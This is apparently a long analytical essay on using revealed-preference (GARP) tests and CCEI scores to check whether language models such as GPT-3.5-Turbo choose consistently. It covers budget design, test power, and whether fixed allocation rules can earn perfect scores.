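Claude 3 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash passed at the 1% level. Five others passed at 5%, namely a January 2024 version of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5-110B, Llama 3.2 1B and Mixtral 8x22B. A version of Mistral Large and another version of Gemini 1.5 Flash passed only at 10%. Seror gives the total as 39 models, but his results table lists 37.

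If all 39 models had chosen at random and independently of one another, the chance of seven or more passing at the 5% level would have been less than 1%. So at least some of the models probably answer in a consistent pattern, but we can't tell which of the seven passed by luck. Many of the models are also related versions from the same developer, which makes the true probability harder to judge.

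At the other end, five models scored below more than 95% of their random data sets, when about two would be expected to by chance. Random choices don't usually contradict one another as often as possible, so a score far below the random average may come from a systematic rule that happens to produce contradictions. The model in the original three-round example followed such a rule, since it kept favouring the good with the poorer return. Five models are only weak evidence for this explanation.

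The CCEIs were very low. The best model scored 0.417, which would be far below the average for random choices on Chen and colleagues' budgets. In this experiment, though, random data sets typically scored only about 0.31, judging by the scores of models that ranked near the middle of their random distributions. Seror warns that the scores probably understate the models' consistency because the lists of options were limited.

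The same CCEI can also mean different things for two models in the same experiment. Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-4o both scored 0.333, but only 4.5% of random data sets reached that score for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 30.1% for GPT-4o. Each model had its own randomly drawn lists, and Llama 3.2 1B gave 149 valid answers while GPT-4o gave all 160. The ranking accounts for both differences, which a fixed CCEI cut-off could not do.

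Three models with budget-line scores also appear in Seror's results, though not always in the same version.

| Model | Mean CCEI on risk budgets | CCEI on moral questions | Random data sets that did as well on moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.998 | 0.267 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.333 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.250 | 83% |

All three models were much more consistent than random choosers on budgets, but none could be distinguished from a random chooser on the moral questions. Their consistency may be limited to points and prices, or they may have stable moral preferences that they can't express through a list of 100 arbitrary options. Because the test places the burden of proof on rationality, failing it does not show that a model chooses at random. A researcher could decide between these explanations by running simulated choosers with known moral preferences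 through the same lists and counting how many pass.

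## Which budget designs make violations unlikely?

A GARP test can find a violation only if the budgets allow inconsistent choices. The analyst sets the prices, the number of rounds and the number of goods before the model answers, and these settings determine how easy the test is to pass.

### Crossing and nested budgets

Suppose the returns on A and B are (0.9, 0.8) in one round and (0.6, 0.5) in another. The first budget buys more of both goods, so its line lies entirely outside the second. The model could have afforded its second-round choice in the first round, but nothing on the first line is affordable in the second round. The two choices therefore cannot contradict each other, so a pair of nested budgets like this one provides no test of GARP.

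Two budget lines cross only if one round has the better return on A and the other has the better return on B. If all the combinations of returns that Chen and colleagues allowed are equally likely, about 59% of the pairs of rounds cross. In a 25-round run, an average of about 178 of the 300 pairs could therefore produce a contradiction, and the rest are nested. Without their rule that at least one return must be 0.5 or more, only half of the pairs would cross.

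### How different should two budgets be?

For two rounds to produce a violation, their budget lines must cross and each answer must fall on the part of its line that lies below the other line. We can calculate how often this happens for mirror-image budgets, with prices (1, r) in one round and (r, 1) in the other, where r is greater than 1. Rounds 1 and 2 of the original example have r = 2.

Let w be the share of points that a chooser puts into A in the first round, when A is the cheaper good. At the second round's prices, the resulting bundle costs this share of the budget:

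wr + (1 − w)/r.

The share is below 1 when w is below 1/(1 + r). By symmetry, the second bundle is affordable in the first round, with points to spare, when the share on B in the second round is below 1/(1 + r). A violation requires both. A uniform random chooser meets each condition with probability 1/(1 + r), so

chance of a violation = 1/(1 + r)².

The lowest CCEI that the pair can produce is 1/r. This happens when the chooser spends everything on the more expensive good both times, so w = 0 and both cost ratios are 1/r. The other columns in this table use the same cost formula.

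| r | Chance of a violation | Lowest possible CCEI | Chance of a CCEI below 0.95 | Average CCEI of random choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 23% | 0.91 | 5% | 0.993 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0.67 | 12% | 0.982 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.50 | 9% | 0.981 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.25 | 3% | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.10 | 0.7% | 0.998 |

As the two budgets become more different, violations become rarer but lower the CCEI more, so the best choice of r depends on the score. For a pass-or-fail GARP test, r should be close to 1. For the CCEI, the average score of random choices is lowest when r is about 1.8. If r is below about 1.05, the pair can never bring the CCEI below 0.95, so a model could violate GARP every time and still meet Varian's customary threshold.

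With any pair of budgets, a random chooser violates GARP with probability at most 1/4. Suppose A is cheaper in the first round, and buying the bundle where the budget lines cross means spending a share s₁ of the first budget on A, or s₂ of the second. Since A is more expensive in the second round, s₂ is larger than s₁. A violation requires a share below s₁ in the first round and above s₂ in the second, which has probability s₁(1 − s₂). This is less than s₁(1 − s₁), which is at most 1/4. In Crawford and Tian's two-good illustration, the probability of a violation is 9/49, or 18%, which matches the mirror-image formula at r = 4/3.

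These figures apply to uniform random choices. A model that always puts at least half of its points into the good with the better return never violates GARP on mirror-image budgets, because 1/(1 + r) is always below one half.

### What extra rounds add

Extra rounds can only make a GARP test harder to pass, and the number of pairs of rounds grows faster than the number of rounds. Ten rounds give 45 pairs, 25 give 300, and 50 give 1,225.

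The chance of a violation does not rise quite as fast as the number of pairs, since pairs that share a round are not independent. For a simple case, suppose an analyst alternates the two mirror-image budgets. A random chooser then violates GARP if at least one answer in each group falls on the wrong part of its line. With n rounds per group, this has probability

(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)², where s = 1/(1 + r).

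| Rounds | r = 1.1 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 14% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 48% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% |

At r = 10, more than half of random choosers would still pass a 25-round test, compared with about one in a thousand on Chen and colleagues' varied budgets.

Repeating budgets works in this calculation only because the chooser is random. At temperature 0, a language model that starts each round in a fresh conversation would repeat its answer. Even a changed answer does not violate GARP by itself, because two bundles on the same budget line cost the same, so neither is revealed strictly preferred to the other.

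A stricter axiom would count a changed answer as a violation. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people make decisions separately or jointly, reports that random choices would pass its test 9.1% of the time for some pairs of decisions and 5.9% of the time for another. These are the chances of picking the same option twice from 11 and from 17 options, so the tests apparently required identical answers. Another kind of comparison between two decisions would pass 43% of random choices. Over the full set of decisions, the strictest test would pass about one random chooser in ten million.

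People also tend to fail long tests. *GARP-EFM* reports that only 20 of 154 people (13%) satisfied GARP over 50 rounds of dividing a budget among three assets, and that the mean CCEI of all 154 was 0.870. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo and colleagues analyse the same experiment and attribute the low pass rate to the power of the test. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion experiment in which 27 of 168 people (16%) passed.

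By comparison, 61% of people passed the risk test of Chen and colleagues. Both three-asset experiments drew budgets by essentially the same rule as that test. The whole budget buys between 10 and 100 units of any single asset, and at least 50 units of at least one. But the three-asset experiments also had twice as many rounds, a third asset, different participants and a graphical interface, so the gap in pass rates does not isolate the effect of the extra rounds.

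*Ever Since Allais* has better evidence on this point, because Dembo and colleagues also rescored the same people on fewer rounds. They drew 1,000 random sets of 25 rounds from each person's 50 and averaged the scores. They used a stricter version of the CCEI that also requires choices to respect first-order stochastic dominance. When the assets are equally likely to pay out, this means treating two bundles as equally good if they differ only in which asset pays which amount. The mean score rose from 0.875 with all 50 rounds to 0.908 with 25, because the shorter test missed some of the contradictions in people's choices.

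The effect on pass rates can be larger. At least a quarter of the participants had no more than one conflicting pair of rounds among their 1,225 pairs. Someone with exactly one such pair has a 76% chance of passing on a random half of the rounds, because the test can detect the conflict only if both rounds are in that half.

Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a short test to a ten-question multiple-choice exam, which a student may pass by guessing. They ask how many randomly drawn budgets an analyst needs to detect, with a stated probability, any chooser whose behaviour differs from utility maximisation by more than a stated amount. Unlike Bronars's method, theirs doesn't assume that the chooser picks at random. Chance enters only through the budgets, and the choices can be a fixed function of prices and income,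 so the method suits a language model at temperature 0.

Their argument has three steps:

1. Assume that choices vary smoothly, so that a small change in prices or income never changes the bundle by more than a fixed multiple of that change.
2. With enough random budgets, any smooth choice rule that fits the observed answers must then be close to the chooser's actual rule on average, including on budgets that the analyst never presented.
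3. If the actual rule is far from every utility-maximising rule, no utility-maximising rule can fit the answers, and the test rejects.

Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems as mainly existence results, because applying them requires knowing how smooth the choices are and how the budgets were drawn. In a test of a language model, the researcher controls the budgets, so only the smoothness is unknown, but the choices may not be smooth at all. A model that puts all its points into the asset with the higher return moves all of them as soon as the other asset's return becomes higher. Even rounding to whole points violates the smoothness assumption slightly.

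### Does adding goods make the test stronger?

Andrews suggests that using GARP to train language models "may have more bite in richer settings". He notes that the tests of GPT-3.5-Turbo used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and that data are much easier to collect from models than from people. A result from Crawford and Tian seems to point the other way. They prove that if the number of rounds stays fixed, almost all random choices satisfy GARP once there are enough goods.

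Let K be the number of goods. Divide each round's prices by that round's income, and for any two rounds take the ratio of one round's price to the other's, good by good. The theorem of Crawford and Tian assumes that:

- these ratios stay between two fixed positive numbers, a and b, however many goods there are;
- differences in relative prices do not fade away as goods are added, so every possible cycle of rounds contains a link on which the average ratio is at least 1 + ε, for some fixed ε above zero.

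The share of random choices that satisfy GARP is then at least

1 − C·exp(−cK), with c = ε²/(4(b − a)²),

where C is the number of possible cycles among the rounds. As K grows, this share approaches 1.

Random choices over many goods rarely violate GARP because they usually spread spending quite evenly. One choice is revealed preferred to another if the price ratios, weighted by the second choice's budget shares, average at most 1. With even spending, this weighted average is close to the plain average. Around a cycle, the ratios for each good multiply to 1, so if relative prices differ, the plain average must exceed 1 on at least one link. The revealed preference on that link holds only if the chooser happened to concentrate spending on goods with low ratios, which is very unlikely when there are many goods.

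With the mirror-image budgets, violations also become less likely as the number of goods grows. Half of the goods cost 1 and the other half cost r, and the prices swap in the second round. At r = 2, the chance that two random choices violate GARP is 11% with two goods, 6.7% with four, 2.1% with ten and 0.4% with twenty. The chance falls much less when the budgets are more alike, from 23% with two goods to 17% with twenty at r = 1.1.

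The theorem's formula says little about realistic numbers of goods. With ten rounds, C is about 1.1 million. If the price ratios range from 0.5 to 2 and ε is 0.25, the guaranteed share is below zero until there are about 2,000 goods. The simulations by Crawford and Tian show that the effect appears much earlier. They drew prices with about as much variation as in the grocery purchases of 2,100 households in the Denver area:

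- With 10 rounds, more than 90% of random choosers pass once there are 9 goods.
- With 20 rounds, it takes 13 goods to reach the same pass rate.
- With 50 rounds, 95% pass by 20 goods.

With 25 rounds, 90% of random choosers pass when there are 14 goods. Halving the spread of prices (on a logarithmic scale) raises the number of goods needed for that pass rate to 42. Crawford and Tian also simulated the budget rule from a 2014 experiment by Choi and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite as a model for their own. With 25 rounds and 20 goods, 60% of random choosers passed. A language-model test that kept that design but used 20 goods instead of two would therefore lose most of its ability to detect random choices.

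The theorem applies only in the limit, and Crawford and Tian say that adding a good does not necessarily weaken the test. In their example with two budgets, 82% of random choices satisfy GARP with two goods and 95% with three, but other budgets could behave differently.

Andrews can still be right if the extra goods come with enough extra rounds. On the 20-good mirror-image budgets with r = 2, a random chooser violates GARP 32% of the time in 25 rounds, 93% in 100 rounds and 99.8% in 200. A language model can complete 200 rounds with 20 goods each, which few people would sit through. With prices as dispersed as in the grocery data, the test would need many more rounds, since a random chooser violates GARP only about 5% of the time even in 50 rounds.

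Both claims can also hold because they concern different choosers. The theorem is about uniform random choices, which look more like equal spending on every good as the number of goods grows. Equal spending is perfectly consistent, since it maximises the product of the quantities. A language model facing 20 goods may behave differently, for example by overlooking several goods or spending most of its budget on the first few in the list. The theorem doesn't show how often a test would catch such errors. Andrews presents no results from many-good tests of language models, so his suggestion remains a plausible guess.

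### Why three assets can help

The three-asset experiments also seem to conflict with the theorem. Dembo and colleagues argue in both papers that three assets give a stronger test than two, but their main evidence concerns expected utility theory, which is a narrower hypothesis than GARP. Expected utility theory requires that a single function u assigns a value to each payoff and that the chooser maximises the probability-weighted average of u over the possible outcomes.

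In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo and colleagues simulated 1,000 choosers who picked at random over 50 budgets but fully respected stochastic dominance. On a version of the CCEI for expected utility, more than 80% of these choosers scored above 0.9 with two assets, compared with just over 20% with three, although the simulation did not require them to follow expected utility.

All the simulated choosers satisfied GARP, because perfect consistency with stochastic dominance implies it. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about the power of a GARP test, but it shows that a third asset makes it much harder to mistake other kinds of consistent behaviour for expected utility. With two equally likely assets, some of the best-known rival theories reduce to the same formula as one another.

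With three goods, choices can also form longer cycles in which no two rounds conflict directly. This did not affect who failed GARP in the experiment, because all 141 people who failed had at least one pair of rounds in direct conflict.

Testing a narrower hypothesis can also restore power when there are many goods. Crawford and Tian simulated 10 rounds with 24 goods, where 99.96% of random choosers satisfy GARP. They also required preferences to be separable, meaning that the goods fall into groups and the chooser's ranking of bundles within a group does not depend on what it buys outside the group. With six groups of four, at most 7% of random choosers pass. But a model that fails this test may still be maximising a non-separable utility function.

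Checking for stochastic dominance makes a two-asset risk test stricter without new data. When both assets are equally likely to pay, buying fewer units of the cheaper one violates dominance, because swapping the two amounts would give the same gamble for fewer points. In round 1 of the original example, the model bought (20, 40) for 100 points, although (40, 20) would have cost 80. A uniform random chooser makes this mistake in a given round with probability 1/(1 + r), where r is the higher price divided by the lower, or one time in three at r = 2. An analyst could apply this check to the risk data from GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not to food or social choices, where the model may prefer one good to the other.

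### Choosing budgets for a language model

A designer using the CCEI should start with prices that make most budget lines cross at moderate angles. Mirror-image budgets with r between about 1.5 and 2 lower the average CCEI of random choices most. A mix of price differences is better than a single value, because nearly identical budgets can reveal small inconsistencies and very different budgets can reveal large ones.

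Varying income at random will create nested pairs of budgets too, because only the ratio of prices to income matters in a GARP test. Doubling the points moves the whole line outwards, just as doubling both returns does. One way to prevent nesting is to make every line pass through a common bundle. With 100 points, returns M and N that satisfy 1/M + 1/N = 3 give lines that all pass through 33⅓ units of each good, so every two different lines cross. Ten budgets spaced evenly between prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) would detect GARP violations in 97% of random choosers, compared with 75% for ten rounds that only repeat the two end budgets.

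With a single common bundle, however, a model that chooses equal amounts, up to rounding, lands on the crossing point every time, so rounding alone may create small violations. A model that mostly chooses the cheaper asset stays far from the crossing point and could be quite erratic without the test detecting it. The designer should therefore use several common bundles, some of them close to the model's usual choices.

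For example, suppose a model usually puts about 80 of its 100 points into the asset with the better return. At prices (1, 2), it gets (80, 10). The budget line at prices (1.1, 1.2) passes through the same bundle, and A is still the cheaper good. The model violates GARP on these two budgets if it puts fewer than 80 points into A in the first round and more than 88 in the second. Small fluctuations around its usual answer could cause this violation, but they would never cause one on mirror-image budgets.

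The designer can find the model's usual choices in a pilot run, then draw the budgets for the main test and analyse only the main test. Adjusting the budgets after every answer is riskier because it can make violations less likely. Crawford and Tian simulated a method that makes each chosen bundle exactly affordable in the next round. With 10 goods, 97% of random choosers passed, compared with 77% when the budgets were drawn independently from the grocery-based distribution. An extreme price in one round can push the next budget so far in or out that it hardly crosses the others. The method also creates exact ties, which the CCEI can miss.

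Extra rounds cost little with a language model, so 100 or 200 different budgets per run are practical. A longer run will usually give a lower CCEI than a 25-round run from the same model, so the two scores are not directly comparable. To compare the model with people who faced 25 rounds, an analyst can draw many random sets of 25 rounds from the long run and average their scores, as Dembo and colleagues did for their human subjects. The budgets must also come from the same distribution as the human ones, so a test whose budgets were chosen for how they cross needs a separate set drawn from that distribution.

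## Can a model pass by following a fixed rule?

Demanding budgets make it hard to pass a GARP test by choosing at random, but a language model rarely chooses at random, least of all at temperature 0. A more realistic alternative to utility maximisation is a fixed rule that turns the numbers in the prompt into an allocation without weighing the goods, such as splitting the points evenly every time. We therefore need to know how often a chooser that behaves much like the model would fail the test, and whether a fixed rule can earn a perfect score.

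### Building synthetic subjects from real choices

Ex post power replaces the uniform random choices in Bronars's method with choices that real subjects made. Andreoni and Miller introduced the idea in 2002 for their experiment on giving, and Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, set it beside several alternatives. When all subjects face the same budgets, the steps are:

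1. For each budget, collect the choices of all subjects.
2. Build a synthetic subject by drawing one choice at random from each budget's collection.
3. Test the synthetic subject's choices for GARP.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of synthetic subjects that violate GARP is the ex post power.

In the original example, A has the better return in round 1 and B in round 2. If, in these two rounds, one chooser always puts 20 points into A and another always puts in 80, neither violates GARP. But a synthetic subject has a one-in-four chance of combining the first chooser's answer in round 1 with the second chooser's answer in round 2. It then puts only 20 points into the good with the better return both times, which violates GARP. The ex post power is therefore 25%, more than double the Bronars power of 11%, which is based on uniform random choices. If both choosers had always put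 at least half of their points into the good with the better return, no combination of their answers could violate GARP. The ex post power would then be zero, while the Bronars power would still be 11%.

Bronars power and ex post power can also differ with real subjects. Andreoni and colleagues report a Bronars power of 75% and an ex post power of 77% for the experiment on giving. For another experiment, in which people traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, they report a Bronars power of 91% and an ex post power of 75%.

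Synthetic subjects also have a drawback, because each one combines choices from people with different tastes, and those choices may contradict one another. Andreoni and colleagues therefore offer a weighted version that draws mostly from people who made similar choices on the other budgets. With a moderate weighting, ex post power drops from 77% to 36% in the experiment on giving and from 75% to 49% in the experiment on prizes.

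### The synthetic subjects made from GPT's choices

Chen and colleagues drew new budgets for every run, so they could not group choices by budget. They built 10,000 synthetic subjects, apparently by drawing 25 rounds at random from all the runs in a domain and keeping each choice with its own budget. The table compares the share of these subjects that violated GARP with the shares of real runs and real people that did.

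| Domain | Real GPT runs | Synthetic subjects from GPT | Real people | Synthetic subjects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 7.9% | 39% | 95.4% |
| Time | 11% | 26.3% | 21% | 96.6% |
| Social | 19% | 26.0% | 48% | 99.8% |
| Food | 8% | 8.5% | 57% | 99.8% |

Chen and colleagues attribute GPT's low figures to the similarity of its runs. The method relies on subjects having different preferences, and the preferences they estimate for GPT hardly differ from run to run. On this reading, the 100 runs share one stable preference, so choices from one run are consistent with choices from another. Mixing different people's choices produces contradictions because their tastes differ.

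But the same figures can also mean that the test has little power near the model's usual behaviour. Andreoni and colleagues define power as the share of synthetic subjects that violate GARP. By this definition, power in the risk domain is 7.9% for choosers that behave like GPT, compared with 99.9% for uniform random choosers. For GPT, this analysis does not support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that all their power analyses suggest the budgets can detect violations.

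When every run comes from the same model, ex post power adds almost no information beyond the failure rate. If the model's answer depends only on the current budget, a synthetic subject built from 25 rounds of different runs is equivalent to an ordinary run, since both consist of 25 random budgets and the model's answer to each. Synthetic subjects should then violate GARP as often as real runs do. They do in the risk and food domains, within sampling error, and chance could also explain the gap of 7 percentage points in the social domain. The low ex post power therefore reflects the high pass rate and doesn't show whether passing was difficult.

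The time domain is an exception. Only 11 of its 100 real runs failed, and a count that low would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments if real runs failed as often as synthetic subjects. Answers within a run seem more consistent with each other than answers from different runs, possibly because the model's earlier answers influence its later ones. The claim of one stable preference across all runs is therefore weakest for time.

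### How close were the choices to a contradiction?

An analyst can learn more by disturbing the model's answers slightly and checking whether they still satisfy GARP. If small disturbances cause violations, the model needed some precision to pass. Hjertstrand's power curve does this by mixing observed choices with random ones. Andreoni and colleagues propose jittering, in which they add normally distributed noise to each choice, keep the result on the budget line, and find the smallest amount of noise at which 5% of the disturbed runs violate GARP.

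Whether that amount is small depends on how much the answers vary naturally. In the experiment on giving, more than 85% of the choices were multiples of ten for both people, so rounding alone moved many choices by several points. Andreoni and colleagues calculate that if the natural variation exceeded 8% of the length of the budget line, 90% of the people who passed had faced a powerful test. People with the starkest preferences were the hardest to test. For example, the 28% who always kept everything showed very little natural variation.

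Andreoni and colleagues also propose the Afriat power index, which reverses the CCEI by enlarging the budgets until a violation appears. A run with an index of 1.05 would have violated GARP if every budget had counted as 5% larger. They suggest treating an index of up to 1.05 as a sign of a demanding test, to match the customary CCEI threshold of 0.95.

We can work out this index for mirror-image budgets, with prices (1, r) and (r, 1), and a model that divides its points in proportion to the two returns. Such a model spends the share r/(1 + r) on the cheaper good, and its bundle costs r − 1 + 1/r times the budget in the other round. This ratio is the power index:

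- At r = 2 the index is 1.5, so the model's choices are nowhere near a contradiction.
- At r = 1.25 it is exactly 1.05.
- At r = 1.1 it is 1.009, and misallocating 5 points in each round would be enough to violate GARP.

Budgets that lower the CCEI of random choosers most, with r between about 1.5 and 2, are therefore poor at detecting small errors by a model like this. A run with varied budgets will usually contain some pairs that cross close to the model's choices. But the index depends on a single pair, so even when its value is good, most of the other pairs may have tested very little.

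Chen and colleagues did not disturb GPT's answers in either way, so their results leave open how much precision the model needed to pass.

### Rules that earn a perfect score

Some fixed rules satisfy GARP on any set of budgets because their choices maximize a utility function. Below, a and b are the numbers of units of A and B that the model receives.

- A model that always splits its points evenly maximises a × b. This is a Cobb-Douglas utility function, for which the best share of spending on each good never changes.
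- A model that puts everything into the good with the higher return maximises a + b. This is a linear utility function, for which only the total number of units matters.
- A model that puts everything into A every time ignores even the returns. As long as the returns stay between 0.1 and 1, it maximises a + 0.1b.

For the even split, we can check this without mentioning utility. The bundle from round s contains 50 times each of that round's returns, so at round t prices it costs

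50(Mₛ/Mₜ + Nₛ/Nₜ).

If this is at most 100, the two ratios average at most 1. Their product is then also at most 1, so MₛNₛ is no larger than MₜNₜ. Each step in a chain of revealed preferences therefore lowers the product of the returns or leaves it the same, and each strict step lowers it. A violation would require a cycle with at least one strict step, so the product would have to be lower at the end than at the start. This is impossible because the cycle starts and ends in the same round. The even split therefore has a CCEI of 1 on any set of budgets.

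These rules belong to a larger family in which the model divides its points in proportion to some power k of the returns:

share of points on A = Mᵏ/(Mᵏ + Nᵏ).

| k | Rule | Points on A at returns 1 and 0.5 | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Strongly favour the poorer return | 20 | None |
| −1 | Buy equal units of both goods | 33 | The smaller of a and b |
| 0 | Split evenly | 50 | a × b |
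| 1 | Split in proportion to the returns | 67 | √a + √b |
| 2 | Split in proportion to the squared returns | 80 | a^(2/3) + b^(2/3) |
| Very large | Put everything into the higher return | 100 | a + b |

Every rule with k of −1 or more satisfies GARP on all budgets. Rules with k below −1 violate it on any mirror-image pair, because they put too many points into the good with the lower return. The test therefore excludes only rules that respond to a higher return on a good by buying less of it.

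### The proportional rule and GPT's estimated preferences

The rule with k = 1 deserves a closer look because its predictions are very close to the preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated for GPT-3.5-Turbo. It gives A 100M/(M + N) points and B 100N/(M + N) points. Multiplying the points by the returns gives the units:

a = 100M²/(M + N) and b = 100N²/(M + N), so a/b = (M/N)².

If A returns 0.8 units per point and B returns 0.2, for instance, the model puts 80 points into A and 20 into B, and receives 64 units of A and 4 of B.

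A chooser that maximises √a + √b makes the same choices. One more point in A raises √a at the rate M/(2√a), and one more point in B raises √b at the rate N/(2√b). These rates are equal at the best allocation, since otherwise moving points would increase the sum. Setting them equal gives √a/√b = M/N, so a/b = (M/N)² again. In the example, √a + √b is 10 for the proportional split, 9.49 for an even split and 8.94 if everything goes into A.

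For social and food choices, Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which have the form

U(a, b) = [αaᵖ + (1 − α)bᵖ]^(1/p).

The weight α measures how much the chooser favours A over B. The curvature p (ρ in the paper) measures how readily the chooser switches to whichever good is cheaper. At p = 1 the chooser spends everything on the better deal, and a lower p means a stronger preference for balanced bundles. The functions for risk and time have the same two parameters, although in the risk domain α is the weight on the better outcome, whichever asset pays it. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.5, all the functions rank bundles by √a + √b, so these values correspond to the proportional rule in every domain.

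The table compares these values with the published estimates, which exclude runs and people with a CCEI below 0.95. It also shows how many points each pair of estimates predicts for A when A returns 1 unit per point and B returns 0.5.

| | Weight, GPT | Curvature, GPT | Predicted points on A, GPT | Weight, people | Curvature, people | Predicted points on A, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.488 | 67 | 0.618 | 0.335 | 75 |
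| Time | 0.504 | 0.466 | 65 | 0.513 | 0.981 | 100 |
| Social | 0.512 | 0.520 | 70 | 0.735 | 0.330 | 87 |
| Food | 0.501 | 0.491 | 66 | 0.583 | 0.386 | 73 |
| Proportional rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67 | | | |

This comparison uses Chen and colleagues' estimates, but they do not make it themselves. It does not prove that GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the rule, because two parameters summarise up to 2,500 choices in each domain, and other patterns of answers could produce the same averages. The model also can't have applied the rule exactly in every round, because the estimated curvatures differ from 0.5 by four to eleven standard errors.

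A few sample replies give similar evidence. In their comprehension questions, Chen and colleagues asked the model to allocate points at returns of 0.8 and 0.2 and to explain its answer. It chose 80 and 20 in the social domain, as the rule predicts, but 75 and 25 in the time domain and 70 and 30 in the food domain. Anyone with the raw data could settle whether the model follows the rule by comparing its allocation in each round with 100M/(M + N).

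The similarity across domains is harder to explain by taste. There is no obvious reason for a chooser to be as willing to trade meat for tomatoes as its own money for a stranger's, and people's estimates differ a great deal between these domains. A rule that uses only the two returns would give the same allocation in all four domains because it ignores what the goods are. GPT's estimates vary slightly, so the wording had some effect, but the predicted allocations in the table are all within 4 points of the rule's.

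Chen and colleagues find that, compared with people, GPT is closer to expected utility maximisation, more patient, more concerned for others and less fond of meat. These may not be four separate facts about its preferences, because in each case the model's weight was closer to 0.5 than people's, and a single rule that treats the two goods alike would have that effect in every domain.

The model's explanations don't reliably show how it chose either. Its explanation for the 70 and 30 split in the food domain included the reason that meat was more expensive than tomatoes. In that question a point bought 0.8 kg of meat or 0.2 kg of tomatoes, so meat was much cheaper. The split itself suits the actual prices.

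### Does a check on demand exclude fixed rules?

Chen and colleagues recognised that a chooser could satisfy GARP simply by clustering its choices at the ends of the budget lines or in some other area. They therefore tested for downward-sloping demand, meaning that the chooser buys relatively less of a good when its relative price rises. For each run, they computed Spearman's correlation between ln(a/b) and the logarithm of the ratio of A's price to B's. This correlation uses only the rankings of the 25 rounds. It is −1 if a higher relative price of A always goes with a lower ratio of A to B, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

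| | Mean correlation, GPT | Mean correlation, people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | −0.984 | −0.826 |
| Time | −0.966 | −0.788 |
| Social | −0.951 | −0.681 |
| Food | −0.992 | −0.673 |

GPT reportedly responds to price changes more reasonably than people do, but the proportional rule would do even better. Its ratio a/b is (M/N)², and the relative price of A is N/M, so the logarithm of the ratio is always −2 times the logarithm of the relative price, and their correlation is exactly −1.

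A model that always puts 50 points into each good also has a correlation of −1, although its split doesn't respond to prices. The check uses the units received, not the points, so a/b equals M/N, which falls automatically when A becomes more expensive. GPT's mean correlations are therefore slightly worse than those of a model that ignores prices.

A model that puts its whole budget into A also passes the check. The logarithm of a/b is undefined when b is zero, so Chen and colleagues adjust such choices by 0.1% of the budget. If this moves 0.1 points from A to B, the result is another fixed split, with a correlation of −1. Uniform random choosers would average roughly −0.4 for the same mechanical reason. A model that always buys equal units of both goods fails because its ratio never changes, even though this would be sensible behavior for an extremely risk-averse investor.

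A correlation between the points on A and the relative price would be more informative because it would detect any fixed split. The curvature estimates already rule out an even split for GPT, since an even split has a curvature of 0 and GPT's estimates are close to 0.5. The model moved points towards the better return, but the proportional rule does this too, so neither check can exclude that rule.

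### Does a rule count as a preference?

A defender of the test can reply that none of this matters, because revealed preference theory is about choices, not the process behind them. Chen and colleagues claim only that a language model acts "as if" it were rational. If the proportional rule always gives the same answers as maximising √a + √b, then on this view a model that follows the rule has that preference. The utility function also predicts the model's choices on new budgets, which is much of what economists want from a preference.

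The reply is also fair, because people use rules too. *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality* (Halevy and Mayraz, 2022) reports an experiment in which subjects made investment choices one by one and also designed a simple rule to choose for them. When asked which method to use for further problems, most chose the rule, and savings in time or mental effort did not explain this. Nobody would conclude that these people had no preferences about money. But most of the rules they chose did not correspond to any simple utility function, so following a rule does not guarantee consistency, and a rule that passes GARP has a property that many rules lack.

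The reply justifies the score, because a model with a CCEI of 1 on demanding budgets chooses consistently on budgets of that kind, whatever produces its answers. But "preference" then means only a summary of those choices, and doesn't imply that the model cares about the goods or would make the same trade-offs elsewhere. A person who values money today over money next month has a reason that also applies to loans, savings and late fees. The proportional rule depends only on the numbers in the prompt, so it gives no reason to expect similar behaviour in other decisions, or even on the same budget when the prompt states its prices differently.

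Following the rule and weighing the goods predict the same answer on every budget in this format, so more such budgets can't show which one a model is doing. A researcher has to change something that affects only one of the two predictions, such as each asset's chance of paying in the risk domain. Suppose both assets return 1 unit per point, but A has a 75% chance of paying and B only 25%. A model that maximises the expected value of the square root of its payoff would put 90 points into A. A rule that uses only the returns would put 50 there, and a rule that first multiplies each return by its chance would put 75.

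In the food domain, the researcher could replace the tomatoes with something nobody would eat. A model whose choices depend at all on what the food is should stop buying it, while a model following the proportional rule would keep buying the same amount as before.

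## Does the score hold when the same budgets are put differently?

GPT-3.5-Turbo's near-perfect scores came from prompts that stated how much one point buys. Chen and colleagues also gave it budgets drawn by the same rule in two other formats. One stated how many points one unit costs, and the second offered a menu of ready-made options. The model's scores dropped sharply in both.

### Points per dollar instead of dollars per point

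In the standard format, a risk question gives the return on asset A as M dollars for every point invested. The price-framing condition gives it as 1 dollar for every 1/M points, so 0.8 dollars per point becomes 1.25 points per dollar, and a larger number now means a worse return. The budget line is the same, so a chooser that considers only what it can buy should answer both questions alike.

| Domain | Mean CCEI | Runs with a CCEI below 0.9 | Correlation of relative quantity with relative price |
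|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.901 | 34% | −0.053 |
| Time | 0.884 | 48% | −0.116 |
| Social | 0.698 | 88% | 0.267 |
| Food | 0.894 | 49% | −0.499 |

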